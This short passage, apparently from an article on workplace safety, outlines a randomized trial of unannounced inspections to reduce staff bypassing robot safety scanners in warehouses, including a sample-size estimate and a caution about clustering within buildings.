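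Researchers could test this directly by recruiting warehouses that use the same robot model, giving a random half of them frequent unannounced inspections with a modest penalty for each bypass, and counting bypasses in both halves from logs that staff can't edit. If 10 per cent of robots in the ordinary warehouses had a bypassed scanner and the inspections cut that to 5 per cent, a trial with about 430 robots in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In practice the trial would need more robots, because those in the same building are affected by the same managers and staff habits.
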